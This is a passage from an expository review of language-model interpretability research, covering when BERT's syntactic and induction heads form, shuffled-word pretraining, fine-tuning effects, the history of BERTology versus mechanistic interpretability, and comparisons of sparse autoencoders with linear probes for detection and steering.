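To separate real effects from such variation, Sellam and colleagues proposed the Multi-Bootstrap. It estimates the average score over $n_s$ seeds,

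$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{j=1}^{n_s}\hat L(S_j)$$

where $\hat L(S_j)$ is the test score of the model with seed $S_j$. It then draws new samples of both the seeds and the test examples many times, with replacement, to see how much the estimate moves. In one comparison, they swapped gendered pronouns in the pretraining text, either throughout training or only in an extra stage at the end. Swapping throughout gave a lower bias correlation, 0.19 against 0.26. Resampling only the seeds made this difference look significant (p = 0.005), but resampling the occupations as well raised the p-value to 0.132.

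### Syntactic heads form abruptly

Clark and colleagues found heads in the fully trained BERT that track grammatical relations. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) investigated when such heads form and whether BERT needs them to learn grammar. They trained BERT-base with three seeds and followed each run for 300,000 steps.

Their measure adapts Clark and colleagues' test, counting attention between words $i$ and $j$ in either direction for each head $h$:

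$$f_h(i)=\arg\max_j\;\max\left(\alpha^h_{ij},\alpha^h_{ji}\right)$$

The score uses the attention head that finds each grammatical relation most accurately, and measures the share of all links that these heads get right. It overstates how well attention could parse a new sentence, because choosing the right head for a word requires already knowing the word's relation.

In every run, the training loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The attention score jumped at the start of this drop and then levelled off. BLiMP accuracy began its own sharp rise shortly afterwards, while the loss was still falling. To date each change, Chen and colleagues looked for the step $t$ at which a curve $f$ bends upwards most:

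$$\text{break}(f,\Delta)=\arg\max_t\;\bigl[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\bigr]-\bigl[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\bigr]$$

Suppose accuracy is 52% at step 15,000, 54% at 20,000 and 64% at 25,000. With $\Delta$ = 5,000, the value at step 20,000 is 10 − 2 = 8.

A sudden jump can be an artefact of scoring answers as right or wrong. The jumps remained when Chen and colleagues used attention weights and sentence probabilities instead, and when they measured progress by how far the model's parameters had moved rather than by training steps. They acknowledge that different training settings might make the change more gradual.

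The order of events suggests that the heads help BERT learn grammar, but doesn't prove it. Across the 25 MultiBERTs, the attention score did not correlate with BLiMP accuracy. This lack of correlation is weak evidence against a connection, because all of these models had finished training and probably had syntactic heads.

### Suppressing the heads

Chen and colleagues therefore changed the training itself. They parsed the Wikipedia text automatically and added a term to BERT's loss:

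$$L=L_{\text{MLM}}+\lambda\sum_{(i,j)}\gamma(i,j),\qquad \gamma(i,j)=\max_h\alpha^h_{ij}+\max_h\alpha^h_{ji}$$

Here $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the usual loss for predicting masked words, the sum covers all pairs of grammatically linked words, and each maximum is over every head in every layer. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between linked words, and a negative one rewards it. The table gives average results over three seeds, with GLUE and BLiMP in per cent:

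| Attention between linked words | Loss, 100,000 steps | GLUE | BLiMP | Loss, 300,000 steps | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.77 | 74 | 74 | 1.55 | 74 | 75 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 59 | 74 | 2.17 | 63 | 77 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 69 | 67 | 1.76 | 73 | 62 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 74 | 75 | 1.55 | 75 | 76 |

With a constant penalty on syntactic attention, neither the attention score nor BLiMP accuracy showed its usual jump. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for learning complex grammar. By 300,000 steps, the penalised models were 13 points behind on BLiMP but only one point behind on GLUE, which suggests that the penalty mainly affected grammar rather than damaging the model in general.

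"Necessary" is still too strong for BLiMP as a whole, because the penalised models scored above chance. The BLiMP averages at 300,000 steps are uncertain, with standard errors of about 5 points. Since linked words are often neighbours, the penalty also discourages attention to nearby words. Penalising attention between equally close but unlinked words would help separate the two effects.

Rewarding the model for more syntactic attention lowered its loss early in training but made it much worse later, with no clear gain on the BLiMP grammar benchmark.

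Under the penalty, the loss began to fall sharply at about 6,000 steps, earlier than in normal training. The models seemed to be learning a different strategy that relied on more distant context. Their attention depended less on how close a word was, and their predictions improved first on long stretches of text.

This strategy appears to compete with syntactic attention. A penalty lasting only 3,000 steps made the syntactic heads form earlier and the jump in the attention score larger. Longer penalties made the jump smaller, and sufficiently long ones prevented it even after they ended. Removing the penalty in the middle of the loss's early fall produced the worst models. The benefit of a brief penalty was temporary, as the loss at 300,000 steps was the same as in normal training.

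### Induction heads also form abruptly

Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, emerge in a similar way in causal models. Olsson and colleagues found that they form during a short period when the model's in-context learning improves sharply. This period did not coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, and some small models trained on a different dataset went through it too. Afterwards, the models were worse at predicting a token when the one before it had been followed by a different token earlier in the text, as one would expect from a head that copies earlier continuations.

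*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reproduced the change in a small model that had to copy the right label from its prompt. The loss suddenly fell to nearly zero as induction heads formed in the second layer. Earlier in training, first-layer heads contributed directly to the answers, but by the end, cutting their direct connection to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 points.

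Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that training changes the weights of a simplified transformer in only 19 independent directions. They found that three of these account for the induction head. The time until the induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length.

An induction head directly produces the behaviour that improves, so the improvement happens as the head forms. In BERT, grammatical ability rose only after the syntactic heads had formed, and researchers don't yet know what the model learned in between.

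### Pretraining on shuffled sentences

BERT's success on practical tasks may owe little to the grammar it learns in pretraining. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, pretrained RoBERTa-base on sentences with their words in random order, then fine-tuned it on normal sentences. In other versions they kept short runs of words together, drew words at random from the whole corpus, or removed the position vectors, so that the model had no information about order. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

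| Pretraining text | MNLI | PAWS | Parsing probe | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.1 | 94.5 | 87.0 | 91.2 |
| Shuffled, four-word runs kept | 83.8 | 94.3 | 85.6 | 66.9 |
| Shuffled word by word | 82.6 | 89.7 | 79.4 | 59.0 |
| Words drawn from the whole corpus | 71.9 | 58.6 | 80.1 | 65.4 |
| Normal, no position vectors | 63.4 | 57.2 | – | – |

Shuffling the words in every pretraining sentence lowered accuracy by only 3.5 points on MNLI and 4.8 on PAWS, whose sentence pairs differ mainly in word order. Sinha and colleagues concluded that pretraining helps mostly by teaching a model which words occur together. Fine-tuning supplied at least some of the missing information about word order, since accuracy on PAWS fell noticeably when they shuffled the fine-tuning sentences too.

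The last two columns of the table show a problem with trained probes. The probe recovered 80.1% of grammatical links from a model pretrained without any real sentences. Keeping four-word runs together made the parsing score almost normal, but in the agreement test the model still chose the right verb form only 66.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The agreement test is better evidence of what the model learned in pretraining because it involves no further training, and natural word order mattered a great deal to its results.

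### How word order leaks through

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, replied that the shuffled text still contained traces of the original order. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before the tokenizer split them, so the pieces of a word like "flightless" stayed together in the right order. This could teach the model to use the position vectors for neighbouring tokens. Shuffling a short sentence also often leaves some words next to their original neighbours.

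Some information remained even when Ravishankar and colleagues shuffled the pieces themselves, because certain words are more common in short sentences. They tested this explanation with small models trained on randomly drawn words. The position vectors showed a pattern only when short and long sentences had different word frequencies.

They also trained a probe to identify which of two words came first in a normal sentence. With 10,000 training examples, it scored 80% on the normal model, 72% on the shuffled one and 50% on the one without position vectors. This is weaker evidence that the model learned natural word order, because the position vectors in the input already encode each word's position.

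The stronger evidence in the reply comes from other tasks. Winograd schemas ask whom a pronoun refers to. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", the answer depends on who explained the theory. Shuffled pretraining lowered accuracy on these schemas from 73.5% to 62.9%. On WinoGrande, a larger set filtered to remove easy cues, accuracy fell from 62.9% to 55.7%, not far above guessing. Fine-tuning did not make up for the missing word order on these tasks.

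Both papers can be right, because many tasks need little information about order. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) shuffled the input to GLUE tasks and had a language model guess the original order, which recovered most or all of the lost performance. The likely order can often be guessed from the words alone. Chen and colleagues' results fit this, since suppressing syntactic attention eventually lowered performance far more on BLiMP than on GLUE. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) later tested the shuffled models on word analogies and again found only slight differences from the normal model.

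### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuned models often take shortcuts that ignore grammar. They might have lost the grammatical information from pretraining, or they might still have it and not use it. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, tested this with edge probes on BERT-base before and after fine-tuning. The table gives the change in F1 for three fine-tuning tasks, with BERT's uncontextualised input embeddings for comparison:

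| Probe | F1 before | After MNLI | After question answering | After parsing | Input embeddings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.5 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 | −9.0 |
| Constituents | 84.4 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 | −24.1 |
| Semantic roles | 92.9 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 | −13.6 |
| Coreference | 95.7 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −5.8 |

Most losses were small, and several were no larger than the differences between fine-tuning runs. A BERT fine-tuned on MNLI therefore still contains the grammatical information it needs to avoid the errors that HANS exposes, though it may not use that information.

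To find which layers fine-tuning changes, Merchant and colleagues compared the similarities between 5,000 tokens in the original and fine-tuned models. If fine-tuning has changed little, tokens that are close together in one model should also be close in the other. Fine-tuning on MNLI or question answering changed mainly the top layers, while fine-tuning on parsing changed the model from about layer 5 upwards. The changes were smaller for text unlike the fine-tuning data, which may help explain why what a model learns in fine-tuning often fails to carry over to such text.

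Consistent with this, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) found in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* that fine-tuning moved examples with different labels further apart but largely preserved the original arrangement of the hidden states.

### Checkpoints of larger models

The open causal model families Pythia and OLMo come with many checkpoints, so researchers can now study training without paying to train a model. According to Chen and colleagues, Mengzhou Xia and colleagues found in 2023 that causal models of different sizes tend to learn training examples in the same order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) examines the order in which skills emerge in nine models from four families, with up to 13 billion parameters.

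*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) tracks individual features instead of test scores. It uses a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features shared across several checkpoints, and measures how much each feature affects subject-verb agreement. Early checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter Pythia relied on features for particular words and endings, such as "-ans" in names, while later ones relied more on features for general grammatical patterns. OLMo changed in the same direction but may have kept more of its surface features. These results fit the gradual move from words to grammar that earlier work suggested, but they depend on people's interpretations of the most influential features.

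Other measures also change in stages. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) finds three phases in the geometry of hidden states in OLMo and Pythia models that are similar across layers. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) uses hidden states from OLMo-2 7B to predict brain activity and finds that a difference in prediction between the left and right hemispheres emerges along with the model's grammatical competence.

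Such studies can miss sudden changes that happen between checkpoints. BERT's syntactic heads and grammatical ability emerged between about 2.6 and 3.9 billion tokens, counting repeated text. The brain study used ten checkpoints between 1 billion and 4 trillion tokens, each with roughly 2.5 times as much training as the last, so it could miss a change as brief as BERT's. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) covers the start of training more closely, with ten Pythia checkpoints from the first 256 steps, but its first OLMo checkpoints after initialisation are also at step 1,000.

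## BERTology and mechanistic interpretability compared

Two groups of researchers produced most of the work on how language models process text internally. One group, academic specialists in natural language processing (NLP), began with LSTMs and BERT. The other began with image classifiers and turned to causal language models in 2021. Both studied attention heads, neurons and hidden states, often without citing each other.

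### Two communities

NLP researchers held the first BlackboxNLP workshop on analysing neural networks in 2018. It soon became one of the most popular workshops at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences, and in 2020 the ACL gave interpretability its own conference track.

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the mechanistic interpretability community to Chris Olah, who coined the term. The term first appeared publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of articles about image classifiers that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. A circuit is a set of connected components that together perform a task. At the time, most interpretability research in computer vision used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction. Olah wanted a name that distinguished circuit analysis from that work. Researchers from the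 project moved to Anthropic and began to study transformers.

Circuit analysis was new in computer vision, but in language research it continued existing work. Many people who took it up didn't know this, because they came from outside NLP or even outside machine learning. They often joined because of the argument that language models could threaten human survival and that understanding them would reduce the risk. Until mid-2023 they shared most results on blogs, in chat groups and on forums such as LessWrong. Some opposed publishing at all, because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Many academics didn't know about this work, and reading lists in popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often began with papers from 2021 or 2022, after most BERTology research was published.

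Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote this history from the academic side. Wiegreffe coauthored *Attention is not not Explanation*, and Saphra coauthored the study that suppressed syntactic heads during BERT's training. But they credit the newer mechanistic interpretability community with making interpretability popular.

### What "mechanistic" means

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the word "mechanistic". In the strict technical sense, research is mechanistic if it finds the causal mechanisms by which a network turns inputs into outputs. The account of induction heads qualifies, but BLiMP scores don't, because they only measure outputs, and neither does an ordinary probe, because it only finds correlations. A looser technical sense covers any study of weights or activations, including work with probes and attention maps.

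The other two senses of "mechanistic" are cultural. The word can mean work by people who entered the field through the circuits or AI safety communities, or it can mean interpretability research in general. Academics increasingly adopted the label in this last sense, partly because students and funders were looking for it.

These senses of "mechanistic" can conflict. Amnesic probing meets the strict technical definition because it intervenes on hidden states, but it came from academic NLP. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the newer community, counted activation patching as mechanistic but not ROME, the fact-editing work that used it. Graichen and colleagues classed 140 of the 337 syntax studies in their review as mechanistic because those studies examined internal dynamics. Behavioural tests and probing were the most common techniques even in those 140.

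Some researchers want a stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Even the explanation of induction heads would not meet that definition, because it leaves some steps before and after the heads act unexplained.

### Rediscovery or a different kind of result?

In February 2023 Stephen Casper argued that AI safety researchers had reinvented or renamed several existing lines of work. The main example in Casper's *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* is superposition, in which a network uses the same neurons for many features. Machine learning researchers had studied a similar problem under the name "entanglement" since 2012, and in 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used the word "superposition" for word vectors that combine several meanings. Casper also pointed to a 2022 paper that trains a probe to find a model's beliefs about true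 and false statements but does not discuss the probing literature.

Readers disagreed in the comments about the charge of reinvention. One suggested another possible case, because a hypothesis test called causal scrubbing resembles earlier work on causal abstraction by Geiger and colleagues. Another thought the charge was far too strong for one of Casper's other examples, which compared circuit analysis to the automatic writing of programs. A third argued that reframing old ideas can be valuable in itself.

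Mechanistic interpretability has a different goal from BERTology. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes that goal as a complete specification of a network's computation. Anthropic's researchers compared this in 2021 to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The BERTology finding that one attention head attends to direct objects is far from a complete specification.

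Comparing the two fields' specific findings is more informative than comparing their goals. The last pair in the table concerns dictionary learning, which describes each activation as a combination of a few vectors from a large learned set. Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied it to transformers in 2021, and sparse autoencoders are a later version of the method.

| Earlier work | Later work | What was new |
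|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues: previous-token heads in BERT | Olsson and colleagues: induction heads | How heads in two layers together continue a repeated sequence |
| Clark and colleagues: attention to SEP as a way to do nothing | Xiao and colleagues: attention sinks | The first token serves as a sink whatever it is, and discarding it can ruin predictions |
| Vig and colleagues: exchanging activations to trace gender bias | Meng and colleagues: causal tracing and ROME | Tracing of facts, and a method for editing them |
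| Dai and colleagues: knowledge neurons in BERT | Anthropic: attribution graphs | Features instead of neurons, and the links between steps of recall |
| Yun and colleagues: dictionary learning on transformers | Sparse autoencoders | A trained encoder, and later sets of a million features |

The charge that mechanistic interpretability overlooked earlier work is most convincing for methods. Nanda's guide credited activation patching to the ROME paper, although Vig and colleagues had used it on language models two years earlier. Induction heads are the best evidence that the field also produced something new. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that explaining how two heads interact went beyond earlier descriptions of single heads.

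But both communities looked for causal explanations. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues tested whether BERT implemented a whole algorithm, and Ravfogel and colleagues changed BERT's choice of verb by editing its representation of clause boundaries. The split between the communities also can't explain every parallel finding, since the work on attention sinks came from an engineering effort to save memory.

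The groups have since moved closer together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) sets out a joint research agenda. Its authors include staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Casper, and Martin Wattenberg, who had worked on the geometry of BERT.

### Did this research change NLP?

Critics of interpretability often say it has little influence on how people build models. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) tested this claim with a citation graph of 185,384 papers and a survey of 138 people in NLP. It defined interpretability and analysis broadly, including studies of robustness as well as of model internals.

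Interpretability papers were cited more than papers in most other areas, and most of the citations came from outside interpretability. Mosbach and colleagues also examined 456 papers on other topics that drew heavily on one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers, and found that more than a third proposed a new method. Of the 50 most-cited papers on other topics, 28 did not draw heavily on any interpretability work, though such papers often cite it. This suggests that interpretability research influenced many new methods but not most of the field's best-known models and datasets.

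Most survey respondents thought that progress since 2019 would have been slower, but not impossible, without interpretability research. Those who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than others did. 72% of respondents called interpretability research very important for research on bias, while 31% thought it unimportant for engineering large language models. When asked what was missing, a quarter of those who answered mentioned a unified understanding of the results.

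The survey probably overstates support, because people interested in the subject were more likely to answer. The citation graph started from papers at two NLP conferences, so it is weak evidence about the influence of circuits research, much of which appeared on blogs.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns features

Sparse autoencoders allow a more direct comparison between the two traditions, because researchers can test them on the same tasks as probes. An autoencoder is a small network trained to reproduce its input. Here the input is a hidden state $x$ from a language model, whose own weights stay fixed. An encoder turns $x$ into a much longer list of feature activations $z$, and a decoder rebuilds the hidden state from them:

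$$z=\sigma(xW_{\text{enc}}+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=zW_{\text{dec}}+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most activations to zero, for example all those below a learned threshold. Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature adds to the hidden state. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_0$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error, $\lVert z\rVert_0$ is the number of active features, and $\lambda$ is the price of each one. Suppose the hidden state is (3, 4). Features with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild it exactly with activations of 3 and 4, at a cost of $2\lambda$. A single feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of 5 does the same for $\lambda$. If this combination is common in the training data, the autoencoder has a reason to learn a feature for it.

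A sparse autoencoder learns features that nobody has to choose in advance. After training, a person or a language model looks at the texts that activate a feature most and writes a description, such as "mentions of living rooms". *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) therefore describes a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels.

Sparse autoencoders are trained to reconstruct a model's activations using few features at a time, but these may not be the features the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance.

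### Detecting a known property

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes trained on sparse autoencoder features with probes trained directly on hidden states. They used 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. For the autoencoder probe, they selected up to 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on the hidden states.

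Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether a researcher gains anything by having autoencoder probes as an extra option. For each task, they chose the method with the best validation score and then measured it on separate test data, because reporting the best test score from many autoencoders would favour them by chance. With plenty of training data, this procedure chose an autoencoder probe for 14 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Autoencoders also gave no average benefit when training examples were few or one class was rare. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, they didn't help when some labels were wrong and usually did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

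In one example of the last failure, a feature described as "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. Its score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. The description was too general, since the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all.

An earlier study by Anthropic had found a small advantage for autoencoder probes on one dataset. It used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they switched to the highest activation, the share of tasks on which autoencoder probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they also gave the baseline a good way to combine tokens. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they report that promising results repeatedly disappeared when they looked for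 a stronger baseline.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result on a safety task. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests, including some disguised with jailbreaks that were absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe detected even these almost perfectly. A single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

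The team also trained an ordinary probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions. It did worse than the same probe on the original hidden states, so the autoencoder was probably discarding relevant information. The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority because of this and negative results from other groups.

### Steering a model's output

A method that detects a concept well may not be good at steering a model towards it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses with 500 concepts for each of four layers in Gemma 2 models. For detection, a method had to recognise texts that express a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For steering, it had to make the model bring the concept into its answers to unrelated instructions, usually by adding a direction to the hidden states. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept,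 following the instruction and fluency. The steering score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

| | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
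| Autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the autoencoder, and prompting steered far better than either. A probe's direction only has to separate two sets of texts, so adding it to a hidden state does not necessarily produce the concept in the model's output.

Choosing the autoencoder's feature with labelled examples raised its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so poor descriptions explain much of the original failure. Counting words gave a score of 0.914, only slightly lower. Language models wrote the texts, and the vocabulary they used was evidently enough to identify most concepts.

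Jørgensen and Hansen argue that better labels also improve steering. They matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches. On several of the sites, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, though still less well than prompting. This shows that some features have the effect their label suggests, but because only the best matches were kept, it doesn't show that an autoencoder could steer towards any concept a user might choose. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones, so these concepts may have been easier to steer towards.

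### Parts of speech in autoencoder features

*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, September 2026) returns to one of BERTology's oldest tasks, identifying parts of speech. It examines a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features, trained on Llama 3 8B. If the features matched grammatical categories, there might be one for nouns and another for verbs.

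Bondielli and colleagues identified a group of features for each of 17 parts of speech. They ranked the features by their weight in a probe and counted how many they needed before at least one was active on 95% of the words in that category. The groups together contained 498 features, and a classifier that used only these did about as well as one that used every feature. Categories with few members, such as determiners, needed fewer features than nouns or verbs. Bondielli and colleagues caution that this may reflect the number of different words in a category, since a feature for "the" alone covers many of the determiners in a text.

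The groups also overlapped. Their average score was 0.27, on a scale where 1 means that a group responds only to its own category and 0.06 is chance. Features for adjectives, for example, were often active on nouns.

| Input to the probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder features, layer 30 | 0.88 |
| Original hidden states, layer 30 | 0.92 |
| Input embeddings | 0.88 |
| Autoencoder features, random tag for each word | 0.54 |

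The last row is a version of Hewitt and Liang's control task and gives a selectivity of 0.34, so the probe did more than memorise words. But the features were no more accurate than the input embeddings, which contain no information about context. The autoencoder may therefore have lost much of what the model had added by layer 30. Its advantage is that it breaks the information into parts a researcher can inspect, and Bondielli and colleagues do not claim that it is the better probe. They did not change any features to test whether the model uses them for grammar.

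### Which tool for which purpose

A linear probe is the better choice for detecting a property that a researcher can define and label. It takes little compute to train, and it did better in all the detection studies from 2025. It still has to work on new kinds of data, where many lie detectors failed. Prompting or fine-tuning controls a model's output better than a direction from either tool.

Sparse autoencoders are more useful when the researcher doesn't know what to look for. Smith and colleagues used their features to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and corrected this before training the final probes. A feature for ungrammatical text led Kantamneni and colleagues to sentences wrongly labelled as acceptable in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical judgements. Ordinary logistic regression also found many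 of these sentences, but the single feature classified them considerably more accurately.

Researchers can sometimes make such discoveries without an autoencoder, but an autoencoder gives them many candidate features at once, often with descriptions already available online. They can also use both tools, first finding an unexpected property with an autoencoder and then collecting labelled examples to train a probe for it.
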